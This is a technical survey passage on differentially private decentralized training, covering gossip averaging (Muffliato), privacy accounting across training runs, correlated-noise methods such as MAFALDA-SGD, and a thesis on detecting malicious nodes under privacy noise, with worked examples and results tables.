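Zhu and colleagues used DP-CSGP to train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten nodes, at ε = 1, 3 and 10. The nodes sent either 8 or 16 bits per parameter instead of 32, or only half or three-quarters of the parameters. This saves bandwidth but doesn't reduce the noise. The models were about as accurate as those trained with uncompressed messages at the same ε. The theorem covers only milder compression, since even on the best possible network it allows a node to omit at most a tenth of the parameters at random.

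### Correcting for different data

One older remedy is gradient tracking, in which each node also maintains and exchanges an estimate of the whole network's gradient, doubling the size of the messages. Bayrooti and colleagues tested a private version on CIFAR-100 with ten fully connected nodes at ε = 10. Its accuracy stayed within six percentage points of central DP-SGD's, whether all nodes had the same mixture of labels or each had its own labels. The basic algorithm lost accuracy as the nodes' data differed more.

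In DPDL, each node sends its model to its neighbours, which compute gradients for it on their own data, clip them, add noise and send them back. The node compares each returned gradient with its own clean gradient and adds more of its own gradient where the two differ. It then updates its model with momentum, a running total of past gradients, and averages both model and momentum with its neighbours. Yuan and colleagues report the following CIFAR-10 accuracies at ε = 4 on bipartite networks with very uneven data.

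| Method | 10 nodes | 20 nodes | 30 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPDL | 64.0% | 62.1% | 60.2% |
| DP-NETFLEET (several local steps with gradient correction) | 55.7% | 53.9% | 48.3% |
| DP-CGA (neighbours' gradients without DPDL's correction) | 56.4% | 53.9% | 47.1% |
| Basic algorithm | 48.9% | 46.6% | 44.1% |
| Muffliato (noise on the parameters) | 47.5% | 43.7% | 41.7% |

DPDL was clearly the most accurate, but it's unclear how much of its advantage comes from handling differences between the nodes' data. With ten nodes and ε = 8, it beat the basic algorithm by 16.0 points on the very uneven data and by 16.9 points on the less uneven data. Momentum and the extra gradients may explain much of DPDL's advantage. A DPDL node also sends each neighbour four model-sized messages per round, compared with one in the basic algorithm.

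The comparison may also involve unequal levels of privacy. Yuan and colleagues calculate the noise using a record's chance of selection, which they take as the batch size divided by n times the number of records at the smallest node. But each node draws its batch from its own data, so with 20 nodes, a record at the smallest node is 20 times as likely to be selected as in their calculation. The required noise grows with this chance, so the stated ε probably understates the privacy loss.

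Yuan and colleagues summarize their convergence bound as 1/(nε) + c²d/T. Substituting their learning rate into the preceding line and keeping the number of parameters changes the first term to c²d/(nε). Longer training can't remove this term, which is larger for larger models. The comparison between noise on gradients and noise on parameters is inconclusive. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, with 30 nodes in a bipartite network and ε = 4, Muffliato was 2.4 points less accurate than the basic algorithm on very uneven data but 4.3 points more accurate on less uneven data. On handwritten digits, with the same network, very uneven data and ε = 0.25, Muffliato reached 83.7% accuracy and the basic algorithm 69.7%. Muffliato also averages several times per update, so the two methods differ in more than where they add the noise.

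Fan and colleagues' algorithm, PRDO, combines two techniques. The first, Exact Diffusion, corrects the disagreement between nodes. Each node stores its model from before the last averaging step, and its next update includes the change that averaging made. Over time, these corrections offset the pull of the node's own data. The node still sends only one model-sized message per neighbour.

The other technique replaces the gradient with a running estimate v. If g is the clipped gradient of the current batch and Δ is the clipped difference between that batch's gradients at the current and previous models, the node computes

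v(new) = (1 − γ)v + γg + (1 − γ)Δ + γ · noise.

Successive models are usually similar, so Δ should be small, and a node can clip it more tightly than g. With bounds c for g and c_Δ for Δ, the sensitivity is proportional to γc + (1 − γ)c_Δ. Fan and colleagues used γ = 0.05, c = 1 and c_Δ = 0.001, which gives 0.051 instead of 1.

The PRDO experiments used CIFAR-10 with ten nodes in a ring and very uneven labels. PRDO guarantees privacy for single records against an observer who reads every message.

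| Method | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithm | 47.8% | 48.7% | 49.0% |
| Exact Diffusion with noise | 53.0% | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| Exact Diffusion with noise and momentum | 53.1% | 53.9% | 54.2% |
| PRDO | 53.4% | 54.3% | 54.4% |

Exact Diffusion accounts for about five points of the improvement and the running estimate for only 0.2 to 0.4. The lower sensitivity helps less than it seems to, because the running estimate spreads the noise over time without reducing its total effect. Each draw of noise enters v with a weight of 0.05 and then fades by 5% per round, so its effects over many rounds add up to the full draw, which at the same ε is about 2% larger than under Exact Diffusion alone. The tight limit on Δ also means that a record can contribute about 50 times less through Δ than through g, which makes PRDO in practice very similar to Exact Diffusion with momentum.

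Fan and colleagues' convergence bound has separate terms for optimization, differences between nodes' data, random batches and privacy. The first three shrink as training continues. The privacy term is proportional to d/(nε²) and, under the theorem's schedule, grows with the number of rounds even in the paper's most favourable example. A node with a fixed privacy budget therefore has an optimal number of rounds, beyond which the extra noise increases error more than further training reduces it.

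### How large the models are

ResNet-18 is the largest model in these experiments. Bayrooti and colleagues used ResNet-9 for CIFAR-100 and limited the network to ten nodes because they simulated all of them on one 40 GB GPU. Language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and the error bounds grow with √d or d.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this problem. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to a weight matrix. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while thin matrices of rank 8 have 65,536 in total. With the same noise per coordinate, the noise is then 16 times shorter. But if a participant adds noise E to B and F to A, the product becomes

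(B + E)(A + F) = BA + EA + BF + EF,

and the last term, noise multiplied by noise, grows with the square of the noise level.

Researchers have added privacy noise to LoRA and have run LoRA without a server, but in separate projects. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) used a server to fine-tune models with 7 and 13 billion parameters under differential privacy. Its FedASK method improved on earlier private methods by up to 11.5% on a test of general knowledge and 46% on school mathematics problems. *Decentralized Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) removed the server and found the approach practical, but aimed for efficiency rather than privacy. Combining the two would mean losing the server's averaging of all participants' updates in every round, which currently helps reduce the noise. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving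 Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) finds that private LoRA methods lose noticeable accuracy even with a server.

### Noise makes malicious updates harder to detect

Some participants may try to sabotage the model. A common defence is for each node to compare its neighbours' messages and ignore those that look unusual, but privacy noise makes honest messages look unusual too. Palanciyan (2025) studies this conflict in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning*.

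The theoretical argument measures privacy by mutual information. Suppose a noisy message reveals at most b bits about the gradient behind it. The sender's honesty affects the message only through that gradient, so the message can't reveal more than b bits about honesty either. If honest and malicious senders are equally likely, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on any detector's error rate. With b = 0.5, the detector is wrong at least 11% of the time, and with b = 0.1, at least 32%. As b approaches 0, the bound approaches 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

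This limit applies to a single message from an attacker whose gradients vary about as much as honest ones. Palanciyan shows that an attacker whose gradients vary more is easier to catch. For example, if the noise limits leakage from honest nodes to 0.1 bits but the attacker's gradients vary ten times as widely, its message can reveal about 2 bits, and the limit no longer rules out perfect detection. A detector can also combine evidence from many rounds.

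Palanciyan tested the detection of malicious nodes among 20 nodes training a small network on handwritten digits. Two of the nodes were malicious. Each node flagged neighbours whose messages were far from the median and ignored those it flagged repeatedly. In one attack, the malicious nodes replaced their updates with strong random noise. The table gives the test accuracy for different amounts of privacy noise, set by variance rather than by a privacy budget.

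| Variance of privacy noise | No attack | Random updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.3% | 53.1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 94.8% | 50.9% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 92.2% | 48.7% |
| 10⁻² | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| 10⁴ | 92.2% | 92.2% |

Strong noise probably led the nodes to reject all their neighbours and train alone, which would explain why it seemed to protect the model from the attack. False alarms rose quickly with the noise, even when nobody was attacking. Accuracy without an attack was also the same at variances of 10⁻² and 10⁴, which would be very surprising if the nodes were still using one another's messages. Accuracy under attack was low even without privacy noise, which shows that the detector was already unreliable.

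More careful attackers can hide within the noise. Palanciyan also tested an attack called "A Little Is Enough", in which malicious nodes send the average honest update shifted by 0.08 standard deviations in every coordinate. Many of these attackers escaped detection even when the privacy noise was weak.

Stronger noise lets such an attacker do more damage, because the shift grows with the spread of the honest messages. In the calibration example, where the noise had a standard deviation of 10 in each of 1,000 coordinates, the shift would be 0.8 per coordinate, with a total length of 25. If a tenth of the nodes sent it, they would move the network's average by 2.5 in the same direction every round, while the honest gradients contribute at most 1.

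## How repeated averaging hides one participant among others

A node's local DP guarantee counts only the noise that node adds. But a message that has passed through other nodes also contains their noise, so an observer who sees only such messages may learn less about the node than the guarantee allows. This extra protection is called privacy amplification by decentralization. It doesn't reduce accuracy, because it comes from noise already in the messages.

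### A model that travels from node to node

In the simplest case, a single model or running total passes from node to node, and each node adds a contribution and some noise before sending it on. Cyffers and Bellet obtained their √n improvement over local DP this way, on a network where every node can send to every other and picks the next recipient at random. They proved it by tracking the model between two visits to the observer.

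Suppose m nodes update the model between those visits. The observer can compare the model before and after, but the noise of all m nodes covers each contribution, which reduces a loss of ε to about ε/√m. The observer also doesn't know which nodes the model visited. A given node was on the route with a probability of roughly m/n, and this uncertainty reduces the loss further, to about

(m/n) · ε/√m = ε√m/n.

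By this estimate, longer absences lead to more privacy loss. Cyffers and Bellet therefore assume that the observer also sees the model whenever n steps have passed without a visit. These extra views can only help the observer, and they keep m from exceeding n, so each absence adds about ε/√n to the privacy loss. The exact proof gives at most 3ε/√n for ε below 1, which is 3% of ε with 10,000 nodes. The model returns to the observer only about once every n steps, so a run of a few times n steps includes a few such losses.

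Cyffers, Bellet and Upadhyay (2024), in *Differentially Private Decentralized Learning with Random Walks*, extend the analysis to networks where nodes can send only to their neighbours. They relate the privacy loss between two nodes to communicability, which counts all routes between them but gives longer ones less weight. If the spectral gap is large enough, the method comes close to central DP. Even nodes close to the observer can gain some protection, since the model may pass through other nodes on the way.

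Methods that pass a single model between nodes are slow because only the node holding the model can work on it. Koskela and Kulkarni (2025), in *Differential Privacy Analysis of Decentralized Gossip Averaging under Varying Threat Models*, note that this limits how well such methods scale. In gossip averaging, all nodes work at once.

### Muffliato: add noise once, then average

Cyffers and colleagues named their gossip algorithm Muffliato after a spell in the Harry Potter books that fills eavesdroppers' ears with buzzing. In its basic form, each node holds one private value and the network computes the mean:

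1. Each node adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its value.
2. It sends the result to its neighbours and replaces it with a weighted average of its own value and theirs.
3. It repeats the second step for T rounds without adding more noise.

If node u starts with x_u and adds noise η_u, the value at node w after t rounds is

Σ_u (Wᵗ)_{uw} (x_u + η_u),

where Wᵗ is the gossip matrix multiplied by itself t times. The values all approach the mean of the noisy inputs, in which the noise has a variance of σ²/n.

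Plain averaging needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the spectral gap. Muffliato reduces this to 1/√ρ by also using each node's value from one round earlier:

x(new) = γ · (weighted average) + (1 − γ) · x(previous round),

with γ between 1 and 2. On the ring of 100 nodes with a gap of 0.0013, this reduces the factor from about 760 to 28, before a logarithmic term. The acceleration uses no privacy budget, because anyone who had the plain messages could calculate the accelerated ones.

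### How much each message reveals

Let Δ be the most that a node's value can change. Under local DP, a node's Rényi loss is αΔ²/(2σ²), which will serve here as one unit. Cyffers and colleagues give the pairwise loss from node u to observer v as a sum over all the messages that v receives. In these units, the message that neighbour w sends after t rounds contributes

(Wᵗ)²_{uw} / Σⱼ (Wᵗ)²_{jw}.

The numerator is the squared weight of u's value in the message. The denominator is the sum of all nodes' squared weights, which determines how much noise the message contains. The other nodes' noise is what protects u. A small weight alone doesn't, because u's own noise shrinks by the same factor and the observer can scale both back up.

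For any one message, the contributions of all nodes add up to exactly 1, so each message causes one unit of privacy loss, divided among the nodes whose values it contains. If an observer receives T_v messages, the average loss per node is at most T_v/n units. Once the values are thoroughly mixed, every node has a weight of 1/n, and each further message adds 1/n of a unit to each node's loss.

The weights are also the probabilities of a random walk. Imagine a walker that starts at u and moves from any node i to node j with probability Wᵢⱼ. The chance that it is at w after t steps is (Wᵗ)_{uw}. Cyffers and colleagues use this to derive a simpler bound,

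loss from u to v ≤ n · max_w(1/W²_{vw}) · Σₜ P(walker is at v after t steps)²,

where w ranges over v's neighbours and t runs from 1 to T. According to this bound, a node leaks little to observers that a walker from it is unlikely to reach within T steps.

### A worked example on five nodes

Nodes A, B, C, D and E form a ring in which A is linked to B and E, and every averaging weight is ⅓. A is the observer, and the nodes exchange messages twice. B's first message contains only B's own noisy value, so it adds one unit to B's privacy loss and nothing to the others'. B's second message is the average of the noisy values of A, B and C. Each has a squared weight of 1/9 out of a total of 3/9, so the message adds ⅓ of a unit to each node's privacy loss. E's messages add the same amounts for E and D as B's do for B and C.

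| Node | First messages | Second messages | Total by the formula | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and E, next to A | 1 | ⅓ | 4/3 | 1 |
| C and D, two links away | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 |

The formula gives B a privacy loss of 4/3, which can't be right. B added noise only once, so its loss would be only 1 even if an observer read every message. The formula adds up the losses from separate messages as if each contained fresh noise, but B's second message contains the same noise as its first.

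For C, the error goes in the other direction. A already knows B's noisy value from the first message, and it knows its own noisy value because it produced it. It can therefore calculate

3 × (B's second message) − (A's noisy value) − (B's first message) = C's noisy value.

Only C's own noise now protects C, so its privacy loss is the full local value, three times what the formula gives. The simpler random-walk bound, which follows from the same formula, gives 5 × 9 × (1/9)² = 5/9 for C and is also too low.

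Koskela and Kulkarni point out that Cyffers and colleagues count the observer's own noise as protection. This matters considerably on a ring this small, although they expect it to matter little in practice. Even if A did not know its own noise, C's loss would be ⅔, twice the formula's figure. Bellet and colleagues say that neglecting noise shared between messages can make privacy estimates too pessimistic, but the ring is a case where it makes them too optimistic. This is one reason to analyse all the messages together, as later accounting methods do.

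The formula is more accurate when each message mixes more unknown values. If B had ten further neighbours instead of one, all with equal weights and none linked to A's other neighbours, A could isolate only the sum of their ten noisy values after two rounds. Each neighbour would then lose 1/10 of a unit, compared with the formula's 1/12.

The error does not affect the average. Each message gives one equation in the noisy values, and the other nodes' true losses add up to at most the number of independent equations. In the example, A receives four messages and recovers four noisy values, so the total loss is 4.

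### Which networks benefit

The average loss is at most T_v/n units, so a good network is one in which nodes reach agreement after receiving few messages. The number of messages a node receives is its number of neighbours d times the number of rounds, and this product is proportional to d/√ρ up to a logarithmic factor. A trusted server that published only the average of the same noisy values would cause each node a loss of 1/n.

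Besides the synchronous algorithm, Cyffers and colleagues analyse a randomized version that activates one randomly chosen link at a time and has the two nodes it connects average their values. This version needs no common clock, and a node with many neighbours doesn't have to hear from all of them. The table gives the mean squared error as a multiple of the error under central DP at the same average privacy loss, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. For local DP, the multiple would be n.

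| Network | Synchronous, accelerated | Randomized, not accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Expander | 1 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional torus | √n | n |
| Every node linked to every other | n | 1 |
| Ring | n | n |

A ring fails because information has to travel so far that averaging takes many rounds. The ring of 100 nodes needs about 130 rounds (28 times a logarithmic term of about 4.6), in which each node receives about 260 messages, more than enough to expose the noisy values of all the others. Each round lets an observer recover the noisy value of the next node along, just as A recovered C's, so with exact arithmetic no node on a ring gains any privacy over local DP.

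In the synchronous version, a network with every possible link fails to hide one participant among the others. It reaches agreement in one round, but in that round each node sees everyone's noisy value. The randomized version avoids this problem because each node needs only about log n exchanges.

Expanders need few neighbours and few rounds, but the omitted logarithmic factors are large at realistic sizes. In a hypercube of 2,048 nodes, each node has 11 neighbours. If each node gives equal weight to itself and each neighbour, the spectral gap is 1/6 and the theory gives about 19 rounds. Each node then receives 19 × 11 = 209 messages, so the average loss is at most about a tenth of the local figure, compared with 1/2,048 of it for a trusted server. Although Muffliato matches central DP "up to logarithmic factors", its loss here could therefore be some 200 times as high, which is still well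 below that of local DP.

### From averaging to training

To train a model, each node takes a gradient step, adds fresh noise to the resulting parameters, and runs several rounds of averaging before the next step. The extra rounds bring the models closer together, so the nodes need fewer gradient steps, each of which would reveal something new about their data. The privacy guarantee covers all the data a node holds. The newer *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) also analyses pairwise privacy for single records.

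Cyffers and colleagues prove that, when the average loss has to stay within ε, the privacy noise adds a training error proportional to

(number of parameters) · d / (n² · ε · √ρ).

On an expander, this again matches central DP up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires a loss that is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at no less than some fixed rate and so has a single minimum. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty term meets this requirement, but a neural network doesn't.

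### Experiments on synthetic and real networks

Cyffers and colleagues first calculated pairwise privacy losses on four synthetic networks of 2,048 nodes each, running Muffliato for the number of rounds given by the theory. On the hypercube, losses fell steeply with distance, and all pairs the same number of links apart had the same loss. Losses were lower in larger hypercubes, especially for pairs that were close but not directly linked.

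A random graph in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link did almost as well on average, but privacy loss varied widely between pairs separated by the same number of links. A grid mixed more slowly and protected less. In the fourth network, nodes were scattered over a square and linked if they were within a certain radius of each other, as Bluetooth devices might be. Physical distance between two of these nodes predicted the privacy loss much better than the number of links separating them.

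They then used ten friendship networks from Facebook, each consisting of one user's friends and the friendships among them. A randomly chosen person's privacy loss was close to the local figure only towards people in their own cluster of friends. It was much lower towards other communities, such as people from a different school or university.

These results come from the formula, not from attacks, so some of the individual losses are probably too low. The averaging attack in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* eliminates known terms as A did on the ring, and it can recover the values of nodes that are not the attacker's direct neighbours. If every node had added noise once before averaging, the same calculation would recover the noisy values of those nodes, so they would have only local protection. The formula therefore can't guarantee a low loss for a particular pair.

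The logistic regression experiment described earlier used house-price data turned into a yes/no prediction task, with 2,000 or 4,000 nodes drawing a new random graph after each gradient step. With more nodes, the privacy advantage over local DP grew and the privacy losses became more even. Accuracy was about the same as when a trusted server averaged the noisy updates. Gossip therefore averaged the models about as well as a server would, but the server would have revealed far less for the same noise.

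Muffliato also works when participants are absent. In a test of plain averaging with 1,000 nodes, each node had a fixed probability of being available in each round, and the available nodes formed a new random graph every time. When 90% were absent on average, agreement took longer, but the total privacy loss was 0.014, compared with 0.017 when everyone was present. This difference is well within the variation between runs.

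### When decentralization amplifies privacy

The argument that decentralization amplifies privacy has four premises:

1. An observer sees only the messages it receives.
2. Observers don't pool what they see.
3. The other nodes add the noise they are supposed to add.
4. Averaging mixes many nodes' noise into a message before it reaches the observer.

If all four conditions hold, the observer has to separate a node's value from other nodes' noise as well as the node's own, so the privacy loss is lower than the local figure.

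In this analysis, a direct neighbour who sees only some of the messages still learns as much about a node as someone who reads them all, because the node's first message to that neighbour is its own noisy value with nothing else mixed in. Nodes further away are safe only if the observer can't eliminate the other terms from the averages it receives, which depends on the network and the number of rounds.

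Nodes that collude see more than any of them would alone. For a fixed network, Cyffers and colleagues identify the groups that see everything as those for which every other node is linked to at least one member. Smaller groups learn more when their members have more distinct neighbours between them. The average privacy loss to a group is at most the number of distinct neighbours times the number of rounds, divided by n.

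If half the nodes dishonestly leave out their noise, a thoroughly mixed message contains half the noise variance, which doubles the privacy loss it causes each honest node. Each honest node's own noise still limits its total privacy loss to one unit. A merely selfish node has little reason to cheat, because doing so would expose its own value, but that won't stop a node trying to spy on others.

How well repeated averaging mixes the noise depends on the network's design. More rounds spread the noise more evenly, but each round also gives the observer more equations from which to infer participants' private data. On a ring, these equations accumulate too quickly for the noise to protect anyone.

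Drawing a new random graph for each gradient step addresses several of these objections. Suppose 2,000 nodes each have 7.6 neighbours on average and do ten rounds of averaging per gradient step. Any two nodes are neighbours in only 0.38% of the steps. An observer receives about 76 messages per step, and because all nodes are equally likely to be its neighbours, the expected privacy loss for each is at most 76/2,000, or 0.038 units. Over 100 steps, each node loses at most 3.8 units in expectation, whereas a permanent neighbour would lose 100. Because μ grows with the square root of the loss, protection measured by μ is about five times as strong.

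Cyffers and colleagues prove a lower privacy loss, even for a single run of averaging, if the graph is also secret. An observer who knows only its own neighbours can't tell which of the remaining nodes contributed what, so the loss spreads evenly over all of them. This proof relies on the average, so the error on the ring doesn't affect it. Over many gradient steps, changing the graph helps even if everyone can see each new graph, because different nodes are exposed each time.

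Changing the graph protects much less against large groups of colluders. In the same network, 20 colluders have about 145 different neighbours between them at each step, so the bound on the expected loss rises to 10 × 145/2,000, or about 0.7 units per step. This is hardly better than local DP. Changing the graph also can't make up for noise that dishonest nodes leave out.

The method requires every node to be able to connect to every other, which suits an open network better than a group of hospitals with fixed agreements. It also no longer ensures that people reveal more only to those they trust. After 100 steps, the observer has been a direct neighbour of about a third of the network, and each of those nodes has incurred at least one full unit of privacy loss to it. The noise in a single step therefore has to be strong enough to protect a node from a neighbour it has no reason to trust.

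## Accounting for a whole training run, and noise correlated over time

The pairwise formula of Cyffers and colleagues adds up the privacy losses from separate messages, so it overestimated the loss for some nodes on the five-node ring and underestimated it for others. Bellet and colleagues avoid both errors by treating everything an observer sees during a training run as one large noisy message with a single sensitivity.

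### One equation for all rounds

Nodes turn gradients and noise into messages only by adding and averaging. However long the run, every message is therefore a weighted sum of gradients and noise terms, and Bellet and colleagues write an observer's whole view as

O = AG + BZ.

G lists every node's clipped gradient in every round, Z lists the independent noise draws, and the matrices A and B hold the weights.

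Suppose two nodes, U and V, train for two rounds and always average their models with equal weights. Their gradients are u₁ and v₁ in round 1, and u₂ and v₂ in round 2. The table gives the weight of each gradient in each message. It leaves out the starting model, the learning rate and the minus sign because the observer knows them.

| Message | u₁ | v₁ | u₂ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, round 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
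| V, round 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| U, round 2 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| V, round 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

U's message in round 2 contains half of each earlier message because U averaged the two before taking its next step. Every gradient carries its own noise with it, so the same table is both A and B. For n nodes and T rounds, the table is made of blocks of size n × n, with the identity matrix on the diagonal, the gossip matrix W below it, W² below that, and so on. If the links change during training, products of the successive gossip matrices replace the powers of W.

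To describe a particular observer, one keeps only the rows for messages it sees and removes the gradients and noise it already knows. Suppose changing V's record moves each of V's gradients by at most 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Three observers then learn different amounts about V:

- Someone who reads every message can subtract half of each round-1 message from V's round-2 message. This isolates v₁ and v₂, each under its own noise. The squared sensitivity is 1 + 1 = 2, so μ is √2, or 1.41.
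- U receives both of V's messages and knows its own, so it can do the same subtraction. Again μ is 1.41.
- An outsider who reads only U's messages can subtract half of the first from the second, which leaves ½v₁ + u₂ under noise with a variance of ¼ + 1. Relative to that noise, the squared sensitivity is ¼ ÷ 1¼ = 0.2, so μ is 0.45. V's other gradient, v₂, has not reached U yet.

Based on U's round-2 message alone, the squared sensitivity for the outsider would be ¼ ÷ 1½ = 0.17. The true value is higher because U's round-1 message reveals some of the noise.

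The general calculation requires a matrix C such that A = BC. Bellet and colleagues show how to construct one for local, pairwise network and secret-based DP, and for the existing algorithms they consider. If each gradient can change by at most 1, then

squared sensitivity ≤ max over π of Σ |(Cᵀ B†B C)ₛₜ|,

where s and t run over π, the set of rounds in which one record takes part. B† is the pseudoinverse of B, which acts as an inverse even when B has none, and B†B picks out the combinations of noise that the observer can see. Dividing the sensitivity by the noise's standard deviation gives μ for the whole run. With independent noise, C is simply the identity matrix.

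Earlier theorems for central training required A to be square, invertible and lower triangular. The matrix for an observer who sees only some messages is usually rectangular, so Bellet and colleagues replace these requirements with a weaker one, essentially that no message may depend on gradients from later rounds.

### How much the new accounting gains

To compare the two methods, Bellet and colleagues calculated pairwise privacy losses for ordinary noisy training with one averaging step per gradient step. They used random graphs of 100 nodes in which any two nodes had a 20% chance of being linked, a Facebook friendship network of 148 people, 271 servers of the video platform PeerTube, and the 15 Florentine families. The older accounting protected all of a node's data, so to make the comparison fair, they assumed in the new calculation that the attacked node used the same record in every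 round.

For nodes one or two links apart, the older accounting gave no improvement over local DP, while the new one reduced the calculated loss by up to a factor of ten. At distances of three or more, the reduction was at least a hundredfold. These results depend only on the network, the noise, the clipping and how often each record is used, not on the data or the model. The new accounting doesn't change the algorithm or its accuracy. A node can use the improvement to state a smaller ε or to add less noise.

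A direct neighbour still learns a lot. Suppose V averages equally over itself, the observer and a third node, X, whose messages the observer doesn't receive. V's round-2 message contains a third of X's round-1 message, including noise that the observer can't remove. This adds only 1/9 to the variance of the noise around v₂, so the squared sensitivity falls only from 1 to 0.9. The tenfold gains therefore probably apply to nodes two links apart.

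The size of the gains also depends on whether the comparison used the published theorem's formula as printed. The theorem gives the sum above as a bound on the sensitivity, but the definitions imply that it bounds the square of the sensitivity, as Koskela and Kulkarni write it. Using the printed formula would understate privacy losses wherever the sum is below 1, which is most likely for distant nodes.

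### Removing old noise later

Writing a run as one equation also lets us choose the noise for the whole run. In central training, noise correlated across steps has produced better models at the same privacy level. A model depends on the sum of all its past updates, so the noise in that sum matters more than the noise in any one gradient. If each step removes part of the noise added at the step before, the sum is more accurate even though the individual gradients are noisier.

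Pillutla and colleagues explain this with a simple scheme. If z₁, z₂ and so on are independent draws, the noise added at step t is

zₜ − λzₜ₋₁,

where λ is the fraction of the previous draw that the step removes. The observer can partly undo this. With λ = 0.9, adding 0.9 times the first noisy gradient to the second leaves

g₂ + 0.9g₁ + z₂.

The first gradient appears again in the second step with a weight of λ = 0.9, in the third with a weight of 0.81, and so on, each time under a fresh draw of noise. The squared weights add up to 1/(1 − λ²), or about 5.3, so the draws need 5.3 times the variance for the same privacy.

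The table shows the result for 100 steps, with gradients of length at most 1 and μ = 1. Each record takes part once, and two datasets are neighbours if blanking out one record in one of them gives the other. The last two columns give standard deviations per coordinate.

| Fraction removed (λ) | Noise in one gradient | Noise in the sum after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent noise) | 1.0 | 10.0 |
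| 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 10.0 |

Removing all the old noise requires draws ten times as large, so the final sum is no less noisy than if none were removed. With the best λ, the variance of the noise in the sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, whereas with independent noise it grows in proportion to the number of steps. More elaborate correlations reduce the growth to a power of the logarithm of the number of steps.

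In a 40-step example by Pillutla and colleagues, an optimized noise correlation raised the average error of a single gradient from 1.10 to 1.70 but reduced the error of the running sum from 6.02 to 2.34. Complex correlations can use a lot of memory because a step may need many earlier noise draws. *DP-λCGD* (2026) uses a short-range correlation for central training and needs essentially the same memory as DP-SGD. It improves on DP-SGD and is competitive with methods that correlate noise over many more steps.

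### Why the network matters

In a decentralized network, a node's noise spreads before the node can remove it. Suppose U adds noise x in round 1. Averaging leaves ½x in U's model and ½x in V's. If U subtracts x in round 2, its model contains −½x and V's still contains +½x. The noise now cancels in the network's mean but remains in both models until the next averaging step. In a large, slowly mixing network, these remainders last much longer.

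AntiPGD, a method from central training, subtracts all of the previous step's noise. Bellet and colleagues found that it performed badly in a network and designed MAFALDA-SGD, whose correlations take the gossip matrix into account. (The name stands for "matrix factorization for local differentially private SGD" and also refers to a comic strip by Quino.)

MAFALDA-SGD protects single records under local DP. It chooses the correlations before training by minimizing

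(squared sensitivity) × (total squared noise in all nodes' models over all rounds).

The first factor determines how large the noise must be for a given guarantee. The second measures how much of that noise remains in the models after averaging. An unrestricted solution could require nodes to coordinate their noise, which would mean trusting one another. Bellet and colleagues therefore allow correlations only between a node's own noise draws and use the same correlation pattern for every node. Anyone who knows the gossip matrix and the rounds in which records take part can calculate this pattern without seeing any private data.

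These restrictions also make the calculation smaller. With 148 nodes and 380 steps, an unrestricted correlation matrix would have 56,240 rows, while a pattern shared by all nodes has only 380. But working out how the noise spreads still takes memory proportional to the square of both the number of nodes and the number of steps, which is over three billion entries here. Restarting the correlations at intervals keeps the number of steps manageable.

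### House prices and handwriting

Bellet and colleagues first tested MAFALDA-SGD on the Housing dataset, which has 20,640 records with eight features each. They trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units to predict house prices. They distributed the records at random over the 148-node Facebook network, about 140 per node. Each record took part 20 times, once every 19 steps, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

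At the same ε, the test loss over the last 50 steps was on average 31% lower with MAFALDA-SGD than with independent noise. MAFALDA-SGD reached a test loss of 0.75 with half the ε. AntiPGD's loss never fell below 6. MAFALDA-SGD also did best on the other networks tested.

The second test used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. Each node held characters from ten writers, so the data differed considerably between nodes. The model was a small convolutional network, and training used each record 20 times, once every 16 steps. On both the Facebook and the Florentine networks, MAFALDA-SGD was more accurate than the other private methods at every privacy budget. Bellet and colleagues tested values of ε from about 1 to 100 and found the largest relative gains where privacy was strongest. The guarantee covers a single handwritten character, not a writer's whole set of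 characters.

Independent noise might do better against MAFALDA-SGD than these tests suggest, because every method used each record on a fixed schedule, which ruled out the reduction in noise that random batches allow. A comparison using random batches would show how much of MAFALDA-SGD's advantage comes from correlating the noise. The models were also much smaller than the ResNets used in other tests of private decentralized training.

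### When gossip matches a trusted aggregator

MAFALDA-SGD improves accuracy while protecting against an observer who reads every message. In the 2026 revision of their 2025 paper, Koskela and Kulkarni study how well ordinary independent noise protects against a much weaker observer, who reads the messages of just one node. They ask when this observer learns no more than it would from a trusted aggregator.

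If a trusted aggregator published the average of n noisy gradients in each of T rounds, each node's squared sensitivity would be T/n, compared with T under local DP.

Changing V's record may change its gradients in the same direction in every round, in alternating directions, or in some more complicated pattern. Koskela and Kulkarni show that the effect on an observer of U depends mainly on how fast the change alternates. Let the frequency ω be 0 for a constant change and π for one that switches direction every round. At each frequency, V's contribution has a certain share of what the observer sees. An equivalent way to write their formula for this share is

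share(ω) = |R_UV|² / Σₖ |R_Uk|², where R = (I − e^(iω) W)⁻¹.

I is the identity matrix, and i in the exponent is the square root of −1. R combines what arrives after zero, one, two and more rounds of averaging. The numerator measures how strongly V's changes reach U, and the denominator measures how strongly the noise from all nodes k reaches U. Cyffers and colleagues use the same kind of ratio for a single message, but this one covers the whole run.

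The share is always exactly 1/n at ω = 0. If it doesn't exceed 1/n at any other frequency, the squared sensitivity equals T/n up to a constant that depends on the network and the two nodes but not on the number of rounds.

For the two-node network, the share works out at

share(ω) = ¼ / (1.5 − cos ω),

which falls from ½ at ω = 0 to 0.1 at ω = π. The condition therefore holds, and in a long run V's squared sensitivity for the outsider who reads U's messages grows by ½ per round, half the rate of local DP.

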